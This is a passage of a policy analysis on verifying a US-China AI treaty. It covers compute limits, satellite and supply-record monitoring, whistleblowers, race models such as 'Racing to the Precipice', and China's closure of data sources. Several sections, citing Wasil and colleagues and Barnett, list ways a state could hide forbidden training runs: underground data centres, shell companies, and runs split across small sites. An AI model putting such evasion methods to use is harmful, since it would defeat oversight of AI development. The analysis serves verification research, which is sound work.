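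States detect nuclear explosions with an international network of about 300 sensor stations, which pick up sound waves and particles in the air. A forbidden AI training run has no such signature, because chips give off the same kind of heat whatever they are computing.

Negotiators have sometimes left out of an agreement what they could not check. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1963 test ban did not cover underground explosions because they were difficult to detect. Negotiators on AI face a similar choice when they decide what to limit and how strictly.

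### A limit on training compute

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full treaty. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations; DeepSeek V3 used about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. States would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored buildings.

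Their estimates show how the difficulty of checking changes with cluster size. The power figures below come from a separate calculation that assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power needed | Time to reach the banned amount | Value of satellite images | Value of chip supply records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | High | High |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.2 days | High | High |
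| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 12 days | Some | High |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | 4 months | None | High |
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 years | None | High |

Outsiders can find the largest sites because thousands of chips need substations, cooling equipment and builders. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 100 chips are enough to break the proposed limit in four months, and many factories could supply the 140 kilowatts they need without anyone noticing.

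A higher limit would be much easier to check. If the treaty banned only runs above 10²⁶ operations, 100 chips would need 32 years to break it, and even 10,000 would need about four months. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) focuses on the largest training runs, partly because they depend on huge, visible and expensive sites. He also points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

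Scher and colleagues chose the low limit because nobody can predict what a larger model will be able to do. So a limit that outsiders can check conflicts with one that MIRI would consider safe.

The conflict gets worse with time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 120 in four years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of three to a factor of 60 a year. At the top of that range, the same drop would take just over a year.

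Supply records would help with small clusters, but manufacturers and distributors hold most of these records privately. The records may also omit smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lowest figure would be enough for 1,000 clusters of 100 chips.

Locating a data center doesn't show what it is used for, because a company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could distinguish the two uses by examining the cables, or prevent training by requiring slow connections. Outside observers might get clues from power use and network traffic, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance would require some combination of cameras, inspectors and monitoring devices on the chips.

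A developer could also split one training run among many small sites. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the resulting data traffic, though a competent government might disguise it. Public sources would help little here, because each site could look like an ordinary small business.

### A ban on a line of research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Such work may need only a few people with ordinary computers, so there may be no building for a satellite to photograph.

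The best public evidence would be about people. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named by six leading developers in papers and announcements. They estimate that all the top AI companies together have around 5,000 technical staff, a higher figure because some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, give too little detail to count. Analysts could follow that many careers through public records. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.

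The ban would remove some of the evidence needed to check compliance. The draft treaty forbids publishing prohibited research, so scientists would stop writing about the subject whether they had obeyed the ban or were continuing in secret. When leading researchers stop publishing today, it is a weak warning sign of secret work, but under the treaty it would be almost no evidence at all.

Analysts could still notice if fifty specialists in the banned subject joined the same obscure institute. Somebody would have to talk to them to learn what they did there. The draft therefore provides for interviews with researchers and for American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Even these measures would lose much of their value if AI systems did the research themselves, as Barnett warns.

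### Promises about incidents, deletion and human control

As with the US-China incident channel, outsiders can check a promise to report incidents mainly when an accident harms somebody outside the laboratory.

Governments might also promise to delete a dangerous model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during normal training. Public sources could show that a company had stopped selling the model, but not that it had destroyed every copy.

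American and Chinese leaders have promised human control of nuclear weapons and, by the American account, of military AI. These promises are among the hardest to check. Tenders may show that an army is buying software to help choose targets, but not whether an officer considers each of its recommendations or simply approves them all.

### What do the main proposals rely on?

Wasil and colleagues compare ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres. Five need little or no help from the suspected state: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call all five "national technical means", a term that diplomats normally reserve for satellites and other remote methods. Three more require the state to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The last two depend on chips that report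 where they are or when somebody misuses them.

Public sources are not a separate category in Wasil and colleagues' survey, but they would contribute to several of its categories. Anyone can buy satellite images, and some countries publish customs data. Energy monitoring is less open. Wasil and colleagues expect that governments might have to spy to get data about the power grid.

They also suggest how a state could evade each method. It could put a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, hide the electricity use by building inside a power plant, or buy chips through shell companies. They propose combining methods so that one can detect what another misses.

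Scher and colleagues give public sources a smaller role. They mention open-source intelligence as one of many ways to locate chips, and they recommend pilot projects to develop the necessary skills. Their system would depend mainly on supply records, inspectors and the intelligence agencies of the United States and China. One clause would forbid states to interfere with each other's satellites or to hide things from them, but it doesn't mention permits, tenders or company registers.

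They rate whistleblowers as very useful for finding clusters of any size above the limit of 16 chips. A secret data centre needs electricians and cooling engineers as well as scientists, and any of them might talk. The draft would offer asylum to informants and their families. A whistleblower could also tell analysts what a training run was for, which photographs can't show.

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, makes the proposal that governments could adopt soonest. He recommends that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their internal AI systems can do. This would help prepare for verification and help each side judge whether the other was close to something dangerous. The proposal takes up only a short passage in a paper mostly about other measures, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated.

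In this exchange, analysts could use public sources to check the location of a data centre much better than a claim about an unreleased model. If China gave the location, they could look at the site. If China said that its best internal model was no better than the one it had released, they could not test the internal model and could check only whether the claim fitted the country's known hardware and later releases.

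Barnett also suggests that satellite images, studies of power infrastructure and supply records could partly make up for missing inspections at military bases. These sources could work well for ruling out large sites. A base with no generators and a power line that can carry only five megawatts can't be running 10,000 H100s, though it could still be running 1,000.

### How much do several methods add?

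Combining methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. In this invented example, a state is hiding a data centre. Satellite images have a 30% chance of revealing it, supply records 40% and whistleblowers 50%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

If the three methods fail independently, together they would detect a secret data centre 79% of the time. But a state that used an old bunker, filled it with smuggled chips and employed only trusted soldiers would defeat all three methods. In the worst case, the images and records reveal only data centres that a whistleblower would have reported anyway, and the chance of detection is 50%. Anyone who quotes the 79% figure therefore has to explain why the methods would not fail together.

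Using more methods also produces more false alarms. Suppose each method wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, again independently. If one flag is enough to raise suspicion, the three methods will flag about 14% of innocent sites, or 29 out of 200. The draft treaty allows at most 20 inspections of suspected sites per country each year, so false alarms could use up all of them.

Requiring two methods to agree would reduce the false alarms to one or two out of 200, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting the hidden data centre from 79% to 35%. A sensible compromise would be to allow a private question after one sign and to demand an inspection only after two.

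### Can an unproven accusation wreck an agreement?

A false alarm can do more damage than wasting an inspection. If American analysts publish a photograph of a suspicious building, politicians may demand that the United States leave the treaty before anyone has established what the building is. China may refuse to explain itself under public pressure, even if it has nothing to hide. This worry has some basis in arms control, where the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, saying that Russia had broken it.

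The stakes would be higher under the MIRI draft, which would allow a state with "credible evidence" of a forbidden attempt to build superintelligence to sabotage or bomb the hardware as a last resort. Public images and a few missing researchers would not justify such a decision.

The draft does provide a way to deal with doubts before that point. A state that suspects a breach would tell the accused government and the treaty's officials. The accused government would have to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation was not good enough, the treaty's Executive Council could gather documents, hold closed technical meetings or order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours.

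This is a good safeguard against hasty accusations between governments, but the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Unless the rules exclude the accused state from the decision, either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Public evidence might then help put pressure on that country's government, since other countries could see what it was refusing to explain.

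The procedure also doesn't bind newspapers or think tanks, which can publish their suspicions at any time. Responsible analysts could first show their evidence to the accused government, wait a few days for a reply, and publish possible innocent explanations alongside their suspicions. Not everyone will do this, so officials need to be able to say publicly that they have seen a claim and are looking into it.

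Without public monitoring, governments would still make unproven accusations based on secret intelligence, which the accused country can't examine. If the evidence is instead a public satellite image, China can show that the building is an aluminium smelter and invite journalists to visit.

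## Does greater visibility calm competition or sharpen it?

Public evidence can settle an argument about one building, for example by showing that a suspicious site is a smelter. It is harder to say whether seeing a rival's research clearly makes a government more cautious or more competitive, because history has examples of both. In mathematical models of technology races, information can also have either effect. The outcome depends largely on how close the rivals turn out to be.

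### The missile gap

The usual example of what better information could do is the American fear, in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts the episode. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959. By 1961, when Americans learned that these estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Photographs from the first American spy satellites supplied much of the better evidence.

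Soviet leaders had hoped that the United States would think it was too far behind to catch up and would give in to their demands. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shown how few missiles it had.

The false belief in a missile gap may have sped up the American build-up before 1961, but better evidence did not end it. The United States knew by 1961 that it was ahead by ten to one, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles. Perhaps planners worried about what the Soviet Union would build next, or wanted a large lead for its own sake. The episode is good evidence that overestimating a rival can speed up a race, but it gives little reason to expect that accurate information will stop one.

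The atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Yet the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become clear, according to Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. In both cases the correction came after the government had committed money and people. Monitoring probably has its best chance of calming a race before that commitment is made.

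### Open programmes that alarmed others

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project suggests that openness does not always reassure competitors. Japan presented its plans to foreign experts at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the ten-year project in 1982. It aimed to build a new kind of computer that could reason with stored knowledge by running many logical steps at once. The project published its research and received foreign visitors.

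The Japanese project alarmed many foreign observers. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck described it as a challenge to American leadership in computing and called for a national response. That year Britain started its Alvey programme for advanced computing, and the Pentagon's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative. Neither was purely a reaction to Japan, since researchers who already wanted more money could use the Japanese project to argue for it. The project ended in the 1990s with working prototypes but little commercial effect.

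In 1981, outsiders could see mostly the programme's ambitions. The results that would have calmed them did not exist for another decade. An open research plan can therefore alarm people more than the research deserves, so an analyst who reports the plan should also report how much of it the programme has achieved.

Real achievements can have the same effect. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, in full view of the world. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite project a low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he raised its priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. The Americans competed harder once they had a more accurate picture of Soviet rocketry.

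### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. In this model, information can make the race more dangerous.

Each team's capability is drawn at random from 0 to m, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

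A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values its rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e is 1, the team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams can see both capabilities, and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard would have to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − gap. Winning that way would be worth about s − gap to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The laggard therefore leaves the leader alone as long as:

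(1 − e) × s ≥ s − gap, which means s ≤ gap ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses 0.9.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by m, and a win is worth s × e more than a loss. But the cut also adds danger in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the harm balance when s × e ÷ m = ½, so s = m ÷ (2e), again up to a maximum of 1.

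With m and e both equal to 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety of one half. When both capabilities are visible, safety equals the gap between them, which averages one third for two random capabilities. Visibility therefore raises the average risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. It lowers the risk only when the gap is above one half, which happens a quarter of the time.

This comparison is a poor guide to monitoring, though, because a real laboratory knows a good deal about its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers knew almost nothing about how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true of a company that tests its models every week, so monitoring mostly adds knowledge of the other side.

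When each team knows only its own capability, x, the model gives a safety level of x ÷ (1 + e), which is half of the team's capability when e = 1. The stronger team wins, and the stronger of two random teams has an average capability of two thirds, so average safety is again one third. **With m and e equal to 1, revealing the rival's capability does not change the average risk**, and all the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability.

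Other values give different results. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1, e = 1 | 50% safe | 33% safe | 33% safe |
| m = 1, e = 0.5 | 100% | 44% | 58% |
| m = 2, e = 1 | 100% | 67% | 58% |

The second row describes rivals who mind losing only half as much. Seeing the other side's capability helps here, because a laggard that can live with the leader's success has little reason to chase it, and the leader can see that it has room to be careful. In the third row, capability matters more relative to cutting corners, and seeing the other side does harm. A team that knows only its own strength takes big risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are visible, two strong teams will also take big risks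 if they are close.

### How much does a small lead decide?

In this first model the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead settles the race. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a quantity they call decisiveness, written here as d:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if d is 1, about 65% of the time if d is 6, and nearly always if d is 50.

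They found that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting safety then gives a better chance of winning. They also found that races are safer when both sides can see each other's capabilities, except when decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with capabilities from 0 to 1.44 and e at 0.9, this changes at a decisiveness of 6. Below that, two close rivals who can see each other gain little from cutting corners and soon become more careful. A weak team that cannot see its rival keeps taking risks for longer because it assumes it is behind.

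Beliefs about the technology therefore matter as much as beliefs about the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous, citing the excitement over language models in 2023 as an example. Three years of fast progress have made that excitement look less unfounded. If laboratories now believe that a lead of a few months could decide everything, their situation is one in which, according to the model, visibility between close rivals does harm.

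They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side benefits less from its own caution, and in their results the risk rises regardless of what the two sides know. This seems to describe AI better, since a model doesn't have to be the world's best to do damage.

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort historical cases by how far apart rivals were and whether they could see the gap. In their account, the missile race involved a wide, hidden gap and Sputnik a narrow, visible one, and both led to racing. Their example of a narrow, hidden gap is South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which built six weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. Most states that signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were visibly far behind the nuclear powers, and few tried to catch up.

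The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them with the model in mind. Two of them are also hard to separate, because the Sputnik launch appears to have both revealed the truth about satellites and helped to spread a false belief about missiles. The rocket was a version of the first Soviet intercontinental missile, so the launch made Khrushchev's boasts more believable.

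A wide gap between rivals is not always safer than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, considers states that can use a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that a wider gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A laggard that is far behind may be desperate enough to take a gamble that a close competitor would not need.

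### What if the rivals can agree?

The conclusions of *Racing to the Precipice* depend heavily on two assumptions. The teams choose their safety effort once, at the same time and with no agreement, and they can't see each other's safety effort before choosing, even when they can see each other's capabilities.

Suppose two teams have e = 0.5 and a visible gap of 0.2. Without an agreement, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which makes the outcome worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the laggard. If both promised full safety, the leader would win with no risk of disaster, and the outcome would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the laggard, so both should want that deal. But the laggard could then secretly cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race, and get almost 0.8, so the deal holds only if the leader can see how careful the laggard is.

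Public sources reveal much more about AI capabilities than about safety work. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders can't see how long a laboratory has spent checking a model still in development. So monitoring may show close rivals how small the gap in capability between them is, which gives them a reason to do less safety work, without showing them the safety work that would let them agree not to.

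Visibility can also remove the reason to sign a safety agreement. With m and e both equal to 1, two teams that don't yet know who is ahead would each gain if both promised full safety, because the value of the race to each would rise from one sixth to one half. Once the gap is visible, the laggard knows that it will lose and that it will get nothing from the leader's success, however safe the leader is, so the leader would have to offer something else. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of gap, so negotiators would need a good estimate of the gap.

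Rivals can also restrain each other without a formal agreement if each can see and respond to what the other does. *Racing to Ruin*, a July 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms whose research carries a growing risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. Each firm can stop but can't restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. If that information arrives slowly, it can be rational for both to race for ever, and disaster is then certain.

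Faster detection does not always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is very low, both firms race. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally now loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring between two suspicious governments could therefore do some harm before further improvement helps.

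In their next paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up, slow down and pause instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can slow to the pace of safety research out of self-interest. In between, either can happen, depending largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

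Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's new capabilities only after a lag of L, the firm can race in secret for that long and gain a lasting lead of:

L × (1 − g)

For example, if safety research slows development to half of full speed and the lag is six months, a party that cheated would gain three months' worth of full-speed development before anyone could respond. A longer lag makes cheating more tempting. A six-month lag is realistic, since OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

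The temptation is probably stronger than the model implies, because the model assumes that a hidden capability gives its owner no benefit until the lag is over. Anthropic's staff used Mythos in their own work before its release, so a real company can benefit from an AI model before its rivals know about it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, inside the companies. Public sources can shorten the lag only a little, through clues such as hiring and electricity use. The model is about firms. Fudenberg and Koh think it might apply to the United States and China, but neither government would easily accept the other's evaluators in its laboratories.

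### Why a state may fear being seen

An inspector who checks whether a country is keeping a promise will also see other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. A deal has to make one side's conduct visible enough for the other to trust it, without giving the inspecting government such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal.

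In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches. Leaving out the discount for future years, the first state keeps the deal if:

[p + t × (1 − p)] × S ≥ p × G − k

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and t is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the new weapons, k is the cost of trying, and S is the value of the deal the cheat would lose.

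If p is 10%, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 8, the detection rate has to be at least 44%. Satellites alone might achieve 30%, which is too low. Inspectors could raise it to 60%, but suppose that inspections achieving more than 40% would also reveal where the country's defences are weak enough to attack. Then no level of inspection works, even though both sides would be better off with a deal. If inspections became dangerous only above 55%, the two sides could settle on a detection rate between 44% and 55%.

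Saddam Hussein's Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, and he lived in some of the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding something. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them in full and there would have been no war in 2003. The claim about the war is bold, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might have found another reason to invade.

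Visibility can unsettle a country's friends as well as its enemies. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and British officials feared that the French would stop believing it if they learned of the shortage.

The great powers managed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies and journalists could see them. They could not limit military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making military ones. Large AI data centres are as easy for outsiders to find as battleships were, but their use can change as quickly as an aircraft factory's.

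Monitoring that needs no permission can make a deal possible without inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that American and Soviet talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded because satellites had improved. Satellites could not track the smaller mobile missiles that the two sides wanted to ban in the 1980s, so that ban required inspections.

The United States first proposed that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. Americans devised a sensor that could be placed at the gate of a missile factory to recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

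AI has the same trade-off. If China let inspectors count the chips in its data centres, they could check whether it was keeping to a limit on training. They would also learn how well American export controls were working and which smuggled chips had got through. Washington could use that knowledge to tighten the controls, so Beijing has a reason to refuse even if it intends to comply. A device that reported only whether a training run had exceeded the limit would be easier to accept, for the same reason the factory sensor was.

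Public monitoring reveals weaknesses without the consent of those monitored, and this information can reassure the country that collects it while frightening the country it describes. The Soviet Union would not have volunteered in 1961 that it had four missiles, and a Chinese company may be just as unhappy to see a foreign estimate of its chip supply.

### The gap in the argument over pacing

In September 2026 the size and direction of the gap became part of an argument over whether to slow AI down. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a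 statement on the same subject.

Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Trump administration rejected pacing and argued that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not doing so, according to Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, on the Trivium China Podcast.

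In a diplomatic statement described by Schaefer, Beijing also rejected a coordinated slowdown with the United States or its laboratories. China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Some American critics were similarly suspicious and warned that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

Chinese officials do not dismiss the risks. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that discussed some of the dangers Amodei had in mind and implied that American laboratories were hypocritical. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The Straits Times similarly reports that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, said that China sees the American wish to widen the gap as the main difficulty.

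In these accounts, both sides argue about who is ahead and who would lose by slowing down, but neither cites an estimate of the gap in months. An estimate would help, because the size of the gap limits how long one country could slow down alone before losing its lead. Suppose American companies worked at half speed while Chinese companies kept up the old American pace. A lead of seven months, Epoch AI's estimate of the average since 2023, would last 14 months. At the ends of Epoch's range, a four-month lead would last eight months and a 14-month lead would last 28.

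This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Four days before Amodei's essay, American agencies had claimed that six Chinese companies depended on distilling American models. If they were right, slower American progress would soon slow Chinese progress too, and the United States could slow down for longer than the calculation suggests. An official who believes the agencies should therefore find the argument that "China is not slowing down" less convincing. Chinese officials say that their country's progress is its own, but the more independent it is, the stronger the American reason not to slow down alone.

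A slowdown by both countries at the same rate would raise a different objection, because China would stay behind for as long as it lasted. The pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh found to be stable is better for the firm in second place, which keeps racing while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Applied to countries, this would meet Beijing's demand to be allowed to catch up, but Washington would have to accept losing its lead.

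Amodei's stated objection was to a Chinese lead, not to a tie. But analysts would have trouble telling Washington whether China had drawn level or moved ahead. Their estimates of the gap differ by several months, and outsiders may never have tested the companies' best models.

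## What happens when governments close or politicise the sources?

Analysts already struggle to tell whether China has caught up with the United States in AI, and both governments have made this harder by closing sources. Some closures protect medical records or personal data, while others seem to be a reaction to the monitoring.

### What China closed and what it reopened

The best-known closure affected China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the database behind much of CSET's work. It holds an estimated 90% or more of scholarly publications in China, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). In June 2022, China's internet regulator began investigating CNKI over the "sensitive information" it held about major projects and core technologies, as South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least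 temporarily* reported. From 1 April 2023, foreign subscribers could no longer download the full text of theses, conference papers, patents or statistics. Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) attributed this to new requirements from the same regulator.

Most of the suspended material came back. HKU Libraries' *Important Notice* (2023) dates the return of theses and conference papers at the University of Hong Kong to 1 July 2023, and of census data and statistics to 1 April 2024. East View, CNKI's distributor, also listed these types as available by April 2024 in its *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023). Patents were still suspended in Hong Kong and missing from East View's list, but they are the easiest loss to replace because patent offices publish them. The main collection of journal articles stayed open in Hong Kong throughout. The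 closure therefore mostly delayed research rather than ending it, but a delay of up to a year is serious for anyone trying to give early warning.

Analysts need company records to find out who owns an unfamiliar supplier named in a tender. In April 2023 the company database Qichacha began to require a Chinese phone number. Its competitor Tianyancha opened only for users with mainland internet addresses, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023). Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that the financial data company Wind had blocked foreign users from seeing companies' shareholders and ultimate owners. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the situation. More than ten overseas users told Bloomberg (2023) that they could still use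 Wind's other data.

Some of this access returned too. Shen reports in *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* that Qichacha passed an official security review and announced a platform for overseas users. According to investingLive, the Wall Street Journal had also listed procurement documents among the restricted sources. But CSET's later study of military contracts used notices from 2023 and 2024, so foreigners could still get many of these documents.

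Government documents have become scarcer more gradually. In *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China*, a study for MERICS, Brussee and von Carnap (2024) measured this using gaps in the serial numbers of Chinese policy documents. If numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 are online, for example, number 6 exists but is unpublished. By this method, the State Council published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022.

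The 2024 study used a different method for science policy, looking for documents that officials cited by title but never released. It found that publication of national documents on science and innovation began to fall after 2017. When the study came out, the Ministry of Science and Technology had still not released its five-year plan for the field, which was due in 2022. After 2019 the ministry also stopped publishing the value of grants for national key projects and the names of those who initiated them. For anyone monitoring AI research, these losses are worse than a few months without theses, because grants are among the earliest signs of what a government wants.

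Missing pages are usually not cover-ups. Brussee and von Carnap checked 3,863 links to documents from 2021 and found that 22% no longer worked by July 2023. Only 2% led to documents that had disappeared from a site that otherwise worked as before. They also tested 517 government websites from abroad. About 3% deliberately blocked foreign visitors, half of them in Anhui province, and 10% were broken. China sanctioned their institute, MERICS, in 2021. This gives MERICS reason to judge Chinese openness harshly, so its finding that deliberate blocking is rare is more convincing.

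### Did the monitors cause the closures?

The Wall Street Journal reported that the closures were partly a response to research by American think tanks, including CSET and CNAS. Chinese officials had grown concerned about research that used local public data to study subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organisations. Bloomberg summarised the Journal's article in *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*.

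The Journal relied on unnamed people. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, a spokesperson confirmed that CSET had heard about changes to its CNKI access in March 2023, but this doesn't establish the motive for the changes. China had also begun to enforce new data rules in September 2022, and Brussee and von Carnap give privacy as another reason for restrictions. The think-tank reports were probably one cause among several.

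China expanded its anti-espionage law in spring 2023. Authorities also cracked down on foreign auditors and on firms that investigate companies for investors, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). Brussee and von Carnap think the amended law is aimed at people who find ways around the restrictions. An analyst who asks a friend in Shanghai to look up a company may therefore put the friend at risk, even if anyone in Shanghai can see the same page.

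### Limits on scientists' publications and travel

China's Ministry of State Security has also warned scientists about foreign contacts. In May 2025 it publicised the case of a scholar who gave sensitive data to a foreign organisation in return for chances to publish in well-known journals. The state-run newspaper Global Times reported the case in *State security authorities disclose espionage case involving Chinese scholar providing sensitive data* (2025). The alleged offence was handing over data, not revealing too much in a paper, but the case may still discourage scientists from submitting work abroad. The ministry's social media posts also encourage suspicion of foreigners, especially Westerners, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*.

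China's limits on travel by AI experts began as advice. Around the start of March 2025, newspapers reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) writes in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* that officials feared travellers would reveal confidential information or that Americans would detain them as bargaining chips.

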